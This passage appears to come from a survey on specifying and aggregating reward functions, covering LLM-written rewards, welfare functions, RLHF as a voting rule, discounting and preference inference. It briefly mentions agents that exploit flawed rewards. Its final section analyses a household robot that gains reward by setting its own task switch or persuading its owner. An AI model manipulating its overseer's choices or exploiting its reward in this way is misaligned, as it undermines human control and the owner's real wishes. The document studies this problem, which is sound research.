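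In two main experiments, 30 people designed rewards for navigation on a grid and 60 designed them for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. On average, separate design took 51% less time than joint design, and people rated it as much easier. In new environments, it also led to 70% less regret, which is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. In follow-up experiments with a wider range of grids, separate design took 26% less time and led to 44% less regret. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When each contained all five, the two methods performed about equally, since the designer has to balance all the features at once with either method.

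Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired behaviour and asked for a reward that would produce it. The experiments therefore measure how well people translate a known behaviour into reward weights. The method does not help a designer who does not know whether a robot arm should pass closer to a vase or to a person.

Combining several rewards also assumes that each is independent evidence. Suppose each of five written rewards makes one theory about the true weights three times as likely as another. If their errors are independent, the five together make it 3⁵ = 243 times as likely. If all five contain the same mistake, they provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio is still 3. This matters most when one person writes all the rewards, but different people can also make the same mistake, as the experts who overlooked accumulation did. A different kind of evidence, such as demonstrations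 or comparisons, may help more than another reward written in the same way.

### Rewards written by language models

Engineers can now ask a language model to write the reward as code. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested how well this works when nobody can run the agent first. They had Gemini 3 write reward functions for the pandemic, glucose and traffic tasks from Pan and colleagues' experiments. Each task had two different true rewards. They ranked 500 recorded episodes by the written reward and by the true one, and measured success by the correlation between the two rankings.

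The model wrote rewards from either no description of the goals, a description that a careful person might write, or a highly detailed one by another model that had read the code of the true reward. The detailed description often led to rewards no better aligned than those written without any description. For one of the two true rewards in each task, even the detailed description failed to produce a well-aligned reward. Direct prompting did well when the true reward was simple, such as the average speed of all vehicles. Rewards that trade off several aims are harder to write, and people also have the most trouble with them.

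Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a method in which two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The next step is to judge which is better in made-up pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under lighter rules. The method calculates the feature weights from these judgments. Each comparison concerns the totals over a whole episode, so the method avoids the experts' main source of error in Hungry Thirsty, which was judging how good a single step is.

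When a language model answered these questions from the same written description, the resulting rewards were better aligned than directly prompted ones in nearly all cases. The main exception was one of the traffic rewards, for which the method did worse with the realistic description. No people took part, so the experiment did not test whether a health official could give meaningful answers about imagined epidemics, some of which may be physically impossible.

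The measure of success is also limited because the 500 episodes came from agents in training on the true reward. An agent trained on the written reward might find behaviour that none of those episodes contains, as the larger networks did when they learned to stop the car on the ramp. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train such agents because of the computing required, so a high correlation in their results does not show that the best policy under the written reward is a good one.

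Most existing systems for machine-written rewards train an agent on the first draft, observe the result and ask the model to revise the code, a step that this comparison left out. Revision may well correct some of the misaligned drafts, but it is again trial and error. Unless someone checks the final reward in new layouts and with other algorithms, it can fail in the same ways as the experts' handwritten rewards.

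## Whose interests does the utility function count?

A reward function can work in every layout and with every algorithm and still leave out half the people it affects. In the delivery example, North and South could be two neighbourhoods where each delivery is worth one unit of utility to residents. The utilities for (North, South) are (10, 1) under policy A, (5, 5) under policy B and (1, 10) under policy C. If the utility function leaves out South, the policies score 10, 5 and 1, so the vans follow policy A. They would also drop South's one remaining delivery for any gain in North.

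Averaging utility over all residents counts South but may not improve its service. Suppose 60% of residents live in North and each resident's utility is the number of deliveries to their neighbourhood. The averages are 6.4, 5 and 4.6, so the vans still run A. They would run A whenever North had more than 50% of the residents, so a neighbourhood with 51% of the residents gets the same service as one with 99%.

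Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment*, set two conditions for serving a varied population. The objectives must cover everything any stakeholder considers relevant, and the choice of policy must reflect all stakeholders' interests. They warn that a utility function written in advance may represent average preferences and neglect minority views.

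### Four welfare functions

A welfare function is a utility function whose inputs are the interests of different people or groups. The sum adds the groups' returns, and the minimum takes the return of the worst-off group. The generalised Gini function sorts the groups from worst off to best off and gives the worse-off ones more weight:

G(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ,

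where v₍₁₎ is the lowest return. Equal weights turn it into the sum, and putting all the weight on the worst-off group turns it into the minimum. Nash welfare multiplies the returns and takes the root, (v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ)^(1/n). The root does not affect the ranking, so the product is enough for comparing policies.

If the worse-off of the two groups has weight a, A and C score a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 9a, and B scores 5. B scores higher only if a exceeds 5/9. A weight just above one half is not enough, because moving from A to B takes five deliveries from North and gives South only four.

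| Welfare function | A | B | C | Best policy | Best policy if South's scale is six times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 | 11 | A or C | C |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | 1 | B | A |
| Gini, a = 0.6 | 4.6 | 5 | 4.6 | B | C |
| Nash product | 10 | 25 | 10 | B | B |

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards* (2020) requires a fair solution to be on the Pareto front, treat identical users alike, and satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from better-off users to worse-off ones. If North has ten deliveries and South has one, moving a delivery from North to South raises the Nash product from 10 to 18 but leaves the sum, a linear function, at 11. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rejects linear functions because they generally fail to satisfy this principle.

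A utility function can satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle and still favor an unbalanced policy. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a family of averages in which the designer raises each return to a power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. The ordinary average has p = 1, Nash welfare is the limit as p approaches 0, and every member with p below 1 satisfies the principle. But B scores higher than A only when p is below about 0.78. Between 0.78 and 1, the designer can truthfully call the function fair even though it selects A, which gives South one delivery a day.

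### What each function assumes about comparing people

The sum gives one more unit of utility for North the same weight as one more for South, whichever is better off. The minimum requires comparing the groups' utility levels to find which is worse off, and the Gini function requires comparing both levels and gains. Nash welfare requires neither comparison, but it treats equal proportional changes as equal, so doubling one group's utility makes up for halving another's.

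Suppose a survey measures South's utility on a scale six times as long, which has the same effect as counting South's deliveries in parcels. The minimum again selects A, and the sum and the Gini function select C. Every Nash product becomes six times as large, so Nash welfare still selects B. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues mention this invariance as an argument for Nash welfare.

Nash welfare depends instead on where each group's scale starts. If North also receives 20 deliveries a day from a rival firm and the designer counts them, the vectors are (30, 1), (25, 5) and (21, 10). The products are 30, 125 and 210, so C wins, whereas A and C still have equal sums. The designer has to decide whether to measure a neighbourhood's whole welfare or only what the company adds. Utilities must also be positive, because two groups at −2 and −3 have a product of 6, which is higher than the product of 5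 for (1, 5).

None of the four functions helps decide where to draw the boundaries between groups. If all ten of B's deliveries go to addresses east of a river, the minimum is 5 when the groups are North and South but 0 when they are East and West. Smaller groups would reveal the problem, but Vamplew, Foale and colleagues note that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use two to four. A system with one objective per stakeholder would soon exceed that.

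Researchers also disagree about whether to average before or after applying the welfare function, which is again the choice between SER and ESR. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* maximises expected welfare, but *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment. The second paper's claim is too sweeping. When the welfare function is the minimum, the coin flip between A and C has the highest welfare of expected returns, but every day it leaves one neighbourhood with a single delivery.

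### Two definitions of welfare in one simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, the planner, to set taxes under two different welfare functions. The planner governs a simulated economy of four or ten workers, who are also learning agents. The workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A worker's utility falls with labour and rises with coins, though each coin adds less than the one before. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. Every year, the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and all workers receive equal shares of the revenue.

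One objective is a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to income. A worker who earns 100 coins therefore has ten times the weight of one who earns 1,000. Zheng and colleagues call this objective utilitarian, although a plain sum would weight everyone equally. The other objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and Zheng and colleagues' 2021 preprint defines equality for N workers as

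1 − (N/(N − 1)) × Gini index,

which is 0 if one worker has everything and 1 if all have the same.

The product of equality and productivity is algebraically equivalent to a generalised Gini function of income. With four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. An extra coin for the richest worker therefore leaves the product unchanged unless taxes pass some of it on, because the gain in productivity exactly offsets the loss in equality. The product also ignores effort, so two tax systems that lead to the same incomes score the same even if one makes everybody work twice as hard.

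Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with an economy without taxes, a version of the US federal tax schedule and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In an open world with four workers, the planner scored more than 8% above the Saez formula on weighted utility and more than 12% above it on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The planner's schedule for four workers was neither progressive nor regressive. It had the highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and the lowest on the adjacent brackets, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510. The two objectives led to similar schedules with four workers but different ones with ten. With ten workers, overall rates were lower under equality times productivity, which is surprising given that objective's name. Zheng and colleagues write that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation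 of the schedules.

The choice of welfare function also changed which of the existing tax systems looked better. The Saez formula always scored higher than the US schedule on weighted utility, but the US schedule often scored higher on the product of equality and productivity, especially with ten workers.

The simulated economy is a weak guide to real taxes. *EconGym* (2025) criticises its limited interaction between agents, and *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) criticises its small size and lack of human behavioural factors. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that all workers share one neural network, so no worker can learn a behaviour before its competitors do. Workers can still specialise, because the network receives each worker's skill and surroundings as input. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) found that a fixed tax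 rate is enough in existing simulations of this kind, so the elaborate planner seems unnecessary in them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the welfare ranking assumes people can respond to taxes only in the ways the simulation includes. The workers learned to shift income between years to pay less tax, but they could not hide income. Every member of the population can work, so the welfare functions never weigh the interests of someone who can't. Zheng and colleagues say that their conclusions are not meant for the real world and that leaving communities out of the data could bias later versions. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends stating the reward function behind any future economic policy from such a system.

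### Pooling raters is a vote

Developers of chatbots often aggregate people's interests without writing a welfare function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains on the reward model's scores. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

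P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r is the learned score. The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters really disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the raters but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

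Suppose that when the chatbot mentions the grant, 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. But users prefer the response that mentions it in only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to the response that leaves it out. The low-income students are outvoted, and the score would be the same if the grant were worth 20,000 units to them.

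The comparisons lack the information needed to correct this. If the grant were worth only 2 units to the minority, mentioning it would lower average utility by 0.4, yet every rater would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

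When there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another candidate. Suppose the delivery company trains a reward model on raters' comparisons of its three policies. The 60% of raters who live in North prefer A to B and B to C, and the 40% who live in South rank them in the opposite order.

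| Policy | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |

A wins, but South's raters can change that by falsely claiming to prefer B to C. B then beats C in every comparison, and B's average rises to 0.7, so B wins and South gets five deliveries instead of one. North's raters could respond by ranking B last, which would make A win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive to misreport makes RLHF vulnerable.

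Ignoring strength of preference also gives the Borda count an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and under the Borda count a rater gains nothing by claiming that an answer is enormously valuable to them.

They also measured the effect of pooling in a real dataset, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, one trained only on the harmlessness data in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

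Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative learns a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wide where raters disagree. Ranking answers by the low end of that range cut the rate to 13.4% in one version and 20.3% in another. Both versions judged helpfulness on ordinary prompts with about 66% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. This caution is useful when helpfulness and safety conflict. It could hurt the low-income students, though, because raters disagree about the grant and the low end of its range reflects the majority's view.

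### Results from 2025 and 2026

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what voting theory implies for pooled feedback. The Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which critics say rewards blandness. In the delivery example, this tendency isn't strong enough for B to win. But suppose the raters also see a copy of B with slightly later deliveries, which everyone likes a little less than B. B beats its copy every time, so its average rises to (0.4 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and it overtakes A, which still averages 0.6.

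No rater has changed their mind about A, B or C. This sensitivity to near-duplicates matters for chatbots because a language model generates many paraphrases of the same answer. The way developers sample and filter the text largely determines how many of them become candidates.

Many developers keep only the majority's choice from each comparison. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a reward model trained on these choices follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, and these scores would be the same whether North had 51% or 99% of the raters.

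Training can magnify a majority's advantage. In the idealised case, the trained chatbot's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original chatbot mentions the Pell Grant half the time. With β = 1, the trained chatbot mentions it 20% of the time, matching the minority's share of the raters, but with β = 3 this falls to 1.5%.

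*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares methods by how far average utility can fall short of the best achievable in the worst case. Nash learning from human feedback, which is unrelated to Nash welfare, has the best guarantee. It trains directly on the comparisons and looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a vote. If raters choose the worse of two maximally different answers 1% of the time, the best achievable average utility is at most about 2.34 times what this method achieves. RLHF can fall further short.

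However, a good guarantee for the average does not protect a minority, and the paper leaves the question of fairness open. With only two answers, the one that 80% prefer wins every vote, so Nash learning also pushes the chatbot to omit the grant.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes compressing differing judgements into one reward as an implicit social choice, with no uniquely correct reward to discover. Designers can make the choice explicit by recording each rater's group, learning a reward model for each group and combining the models with a stated welfare function. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues see the PRISM dataset, which labels feedback with information about the people who gave it, as an important step, though its conversations are all in English and its raters are online workers.

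Training a separate reward model for each group still leaves the problem of comparing people. The usual formula determines only differences between scores, so each group's zero point is arbitrary and Nash welfare has no firm basis. Adding the groups' scores is also doubtful, because the size of the differences depends on how consistently a group answers. If 90% of one group's answers favour a over b, the gap between the scores is ln 9 = 2.20. If 75% of another group's answers favour b, the gap is ln 3 = 1.10. The first group then has twice as much influence on the sum, although its members may only have read a and b more carefully.

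### People who discount the future differently

Groups can also disagree about how much the future matters. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) mentions a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, who may well differ in patience. The paper's worked example is about one person torn between work and play, but its numbers can also be applied to the couple. Each day, the robot can either repair the house, worth 0.3 to Alice, or entertain, worth 0.5 to Bob. Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, and the robot adds up their returns.

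| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertain every day | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repair every day | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Entertain once, then repair every day | 2.70 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| Entertain twice, then repair every day | 2.43 | 0.75 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to entertain today and start repairs tomorrow. But tomorrow the robot faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it postpones the repairs again. It ends up entertaining every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

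Pitis proves that no fixed weighting avoids this problem in general. The proof assumes that Alice, Bob and the robot all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that the robot is indifferent whenever Alice and Bob both are. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the robot's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Pitis also assumes that the robot's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match its preferences tomorrow. If Alice values two plans equally, the robot's choice between them depends only on Bob's preferences, so the robot must discount the future as Bob does. By the same reasoning, it must also discount as Alice does when Bob values two plans equally. The robot can meet both requirements only if Alice and Bob have the same discount factor.

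The solution is to make the weights depend on history by multiplying each person's weight by that person's discount factor after each step. On the second day, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. Repairing from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while entertaining for one more day scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the robot starts the repairs as planned. It needs to store only one extra number per person.

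This solution is consistent but disadvantages Bob. After ten days, his weight is about 0.3% of Alice's, even though he enjoys entertainment as much as he did on the first day. The first day's preferences govern every later day, which Pitis considers a strong argument against relying on consistency over long periods.

As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", which gradually mixes the original or updated weights back in. A parameter η controls how long old preferences influence the agent. In a version of the work-and-play example, the person comes to value occasional play over the first ten steps. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's preferences. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105. With η = 0, it plays for five steps before following the same pattern,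 which is worth 2.635.

A designer could also give everyone the same discount factor, and then an ordinary weighted sum works. Pitis leaves open whether an "objective" rate exists that would justify this. With a common factor of either 0.9 or 0.5, a day of entertainment is worth more than a day of repairs throughout the plan, so the robot always entertains and never repairs the house. Alice therefore gets nothing unless the designer also changes the weights.

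## Can a utility function be inferred from what people choose or say?

A household robot can weigh Alice's interests against Bob's only if it knows what each of them wants, and one way to find out is to watch what they choose. Economists call the tastes that would explain a person's choices "revealed preferences" and those that represent the person's actual interests "normative preferences". In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) accept that the two sometimes coincide. For example, a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla presumably likes chocolate better. But the paper identifies five conditions that make a gap between the two more likely. Deschamps and colleagues cited it in their warning about biased utility functions.

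The first is passive choice, since many people accept the default. At four companies, when employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, 25% to 43% were in it six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled employees automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were in it. An agent that inferred preferences directly from these choices would conclude that most employees dislike the plan when they have to sign up and like it when they are enrolled automatically.

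Complexity also distorts choices. Participation in a savings plan is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds on its menu, although a longer menu doesn't make saving less useful. Inexperience has a similar effect. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee once makes a person a third less likely to pay it again the next month. The early payments were therefore mostly mistakes rather than a preference for paying bills late.

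The fourth condition is marketing. Funds that track the same index of 500 large American companies are nearly interchangeable, yet the most expensive charge about ten times as much as the cheapest, and investors pay the higher fees partly because of branding.

The last condition is a delay between an action's drawbacks and its benefits. Suppose doing a task lowers a person's utility by 4 immediately and raises it by 6 one period later, and she gives half weight to everything after the present. Well in advance, the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her, so she plans to do it. When the day comes, the immediate loss counts in full and the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so she doesn't do it, and her action reveals the opposite preference from her plan.

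Cases like this make it unclear whether there is always a single utility function to find. *Debiasing or regularisation?* explains that welfare economists used to assume that people's preferences were complete, consistent and independent of irrelevant context, but behavioural research has found systematic violations. Most of Beshears and colleagues' examples concern savings and investment, so the gap may be smaller for daily choices whose results people feel at once, such as how fast to drive over a speed bump.

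### From choices to weights

Any method that infers rewards from behaviour needs a theory of how people turn what they want into choices. Inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from demonstrations, searches for a reward function under which a person's observed actions would score well. Other methods learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two short segments of behaviour and says which is better.

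Suppose the passenger with back pain drives her own car, and a designer knows that her weight on cost saving is 0.5 but not how she divides the other 0.5 between speed and comfort. If her weight on speed is w, braking at the bump scores 1.85 − 8.5w more than accelerating. If she always took the better action, the designer could infer from her braking only that w is below about 0.22.

Most methods use the same formula as reward models for chatbots. The chance of preferring segment σ₁ to segment σ₂ rises with its advantage in return:

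P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(σ₁) − R(σ₂))),

where R is the return on a segment. An advantage of 0 gives a probability of 50%, an advantage of 1 gives 73% and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. The algorithm then searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If the passenger brakes at 73% of speed bumps, the advantage of braking must be 1, so w is 0.1, as in the original example.

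This formula assumes that people choose the better option more often than not, that they err more when two options are close, and that only the difference in return matters. Suppose instead that the passenger brakes whenever she notices a bump but overlooks half of them. She brakes half the time, so the formula puts w at 0.22, as if she didn't care which action the car took. Watching her for longer makes this wrong estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

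### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Most methods take R to be the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have certain effects and there is no discounting,

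regret(σ) = V*(start) − [R(σ) + V*(end)],

where V* is the highest return available from that point onwards.

The two theories can favour opposite segments. Suppose a van is five streets from its depot and loses 1 point for every street it drives. A one-time bonus of 1 point is available two streets further from the depot. In one segment, the van drives two streets towards the depot, and in the other it drives two streets away and collects the bonus.

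| | Towards the depot | Away from the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −1 |
| Best return available afterwards | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 3 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 95% | 5% |

Without the bonus, both segments have a partial return of −2, so a person who judged by partial return would be indifferent between driving to the depot and driving away from it. The regret would be 0 for driving to the depot and 4 for driving away.

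If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it infers from the 95% that the first segment earned 3 points more than the second, when it actually earned 1 point less. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. It can be harmless when each action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, because the negated regret of a single step is then r + V*(s′) − V*(s), which is the true reward plus a potential-based shaping bonus of the kind Ng and colleagues proved safe. However, the algorithm would have to recover these values exactly, and it has only a limited number of noisy comparisons to learn from.

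Partial return has problems even when people do judge by it. Adding 2 to every reward would make it best for the van to drive around forever, like the car that circled the block. But both segments would gain the same 4 points, so comparisons between segments of equal length would not change, and the data can't show which reward function is right. Knox and colleagues report that this ambiguity did dramatic damage in their experiments.

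Knox and colleagues also show that consistent answers can be less informative than noisy ones. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. People who compare outcomes without error always rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing. They give the same answers whether the prize is 11, which makes the gamble worth 0.5 on average, or 9, which makes it worth −0.5. Under partial return, only the rate of errors shows how much better one outcome is than another. Regret avoids this problem because people who judge by it compare decisions, so if the prize is 11 they would prefer the gamble even when it loses. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret always identify the best policies.

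To find out which theory describes people better, the researchers taught workers on an online platform the rewards of a simulated delivery job, expressed in dollars, and asked them to compare segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. On a measure of prediction error, guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to giving the answer a person actually chose a probability of roughly 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the answers best but left most of their variation unexplained. With few comparisons to train on, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did, while with the largest training sets both always did.

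The regret model also relies on people recognising good decisions. That is reasonable when they are judging how a van moves on a grid, but a hospital patient comparing two courses of treatment may know which one felt better without knowing which was the wiser decision.

### The same behaviour, different goals

An algorithm could try to learn people's error patterns along with their goals. Beshears and colleagues use the example of a household that saves little to explain why this is difficult. The household may care little about the future and correctly foresee its health care costs in old age, or it may care a great deal about the future and underestimate those costs. The savings rate would be the same in both cases, but only in the second would the household benefit from an agent that helped it save more.

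Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that this problem is general. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and every reward function can be paired with some planner that would produce exactly those actions. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner.

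For example, three strange explanations fit the passenger's driving perfectly. She may be fully rational and want to do exactly what she does at every moment. She may want the opposite and be perfectly irrational, always picking the worst action by her own standard. Or she may want nothing and act from habit. A fourth explanation, that she wants comfort and sometimes overlooks speed bumps, sounds much more sensible, but it makes no better predictions.

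When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this doesn't solve the problem. Any full account of the passenger's goals and biases already contains enough information to work out her behaviour. With only a few more words, someone can turn that account into one of the strange explanations by computing her behaviour and declaring it to be what she wants. The strange explanations are therefore never much more complex than the simplest explanation available. The true one may be more complex than any of them, because it has to describe her real biases in detail.

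People infer one another's goals fairly well, but they rely on shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they tend to make. The theorem shows that a designer has to supply such assumptions too, though reasonable ones may not be hard to find in a narrow task such as driving over speed bumps.

### What Twitter users clicked on and what they said

A designer can also ask people what they want. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Economists have traditionally dismissed such statements as cheap talk. Beshears and colleagues argue that they should carry some weight, because they reveal something about a person's goals and can help predict behaviour.

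Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or staying on it for at least two minutes. Although this is prediction rather than learning by trial and error, the designer of a reinforcement learning recommender has to make the same choice of target.

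In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

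| Outcome | Effect of ranking by engagement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |

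Users therefore reported liking the algorithm's selection slightly more overall but its political posts slightly less. If ratings followed a bell curve, users would rate a random political post chosen by the algorithm below a random one from the chronological list in about 55% of pairs. The effect on anger was much larger. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm, so a designer who measured only usage would have judged it a success.

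In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty posts by whether the person said they wanted to see more like them. The top ten contained less anger and hostility. But hostility fell almost entirely because the new ranking removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new ranking also showed fewer posts from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply without making the selection more one-sided. This tie-breaking rule adds a value judgement by the designer that wasn't in the users' answers.

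The study covers one moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Rating twenty posts one by one is also different from scrolling past them. Stated preferences have their own bias, since some people may say they want calmer political news because it sounds better. The results show that users' clicks differ from their stated preferences, but not which is closer to their interests.

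### Asking about several objectives

The designer of an agent with several objectives needs to learn the trade-offs between them, which people find hard to state as numbers. Deschamps and colleagues describe several methods that ask people for something easier. GUTS learns non-linear utility functions in simple one-step decision problems with a provably limited number of questions. DWPI infers a user's weights from demonstrations. MORAL first learns several reward functions from experts' demonstrations, then asks the user questions to find the right mix of them. In MORAL's experiments, a malicious user couldn't teach the agent behaviour that the experts had actively avoided, although there is no proof that this always holds. The same limit would apply to a user with a legitimate wish that none of the experts shared.

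In *IMO3*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ask the designer whether a policy is acceptable, a question managers in industry already answer when they test a new system. Their algorithm generates candidate policies, each the best under a randomly drawn set of weights. It estimates each candidate's results from the logs of an existing policy, so nobody has to try it on real customers. It then shows the designer these estimates one candidate at a time, selecting the candidates whose answers should narrow down the weights most. Finally, it fits the weights to the answers and computes the best policy under them. The chance of an "acceptable" answer follows the same kind of formula as before, 1/(1 + e^−u), where u is a weighted sum of the policy's results.

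Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the utility lost. One part of this limit shrinks exponentially with the number of questions the designer answers. The other comes from errors in the estimated results and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many records. Beyond some point, the designer's time is therefore better spent collecting data than answering more questions.

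The proof assumes that the designer's utility is a weighted sum. Suppose the delivery company's manager finds only the balanced policy B acceptable. No weighted sum ranks B first, so the fitted model must predict that the manager is more likely to accept A or C than B. The manager's answers are clear and consistent, but the algorithm must treat them as partly mistaken. Asking more questions about the same policies would not correct this.

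A user's preferences can also change over time. A car owner who answers questions on a Sunday may give comfort a high weight, then need to reach a hospital quickly on Monday. Deschamps and colleagues point out that most elicitation methods assume preferences stay fixed, and they mention a few agents that adapt when the user's preferences change.

### When the agent can influence the answers

In the cases discussed so far, the person's answers have not depended on the agent, but an agent that keeps learning its reward while it acts may be able to change them.

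Suppose the owner of a household robot uses a switch to choose whether it cooks or tidies. Cooking earns the robot 10 points and tidying earns 6, and the owner is equally likely to choose either. The robot's expected score is 8 points if it waits for the owner to choose, but 10 if it sets the switch to cooking itself or persuades the owner to do so. This calculation is correct because the designer defined the right task as whatever the switch indicates.

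Formally, such an agent holds a probability for each possible reward function and updates it as events unfold. The agent can't push the process in a favoured direction if, whatever policy it follows, the average of its future probabilities equals its present one:

P(reward function | events so far) = E[P(reward function | events so far and the next one)].

Waiting for the owner satisfies this condition, because the probability of cooking is 50% now and is equally likely to become 0% or 100%. Setting the switch violates it, because the probability is then certain to rise from 50% to 100%.

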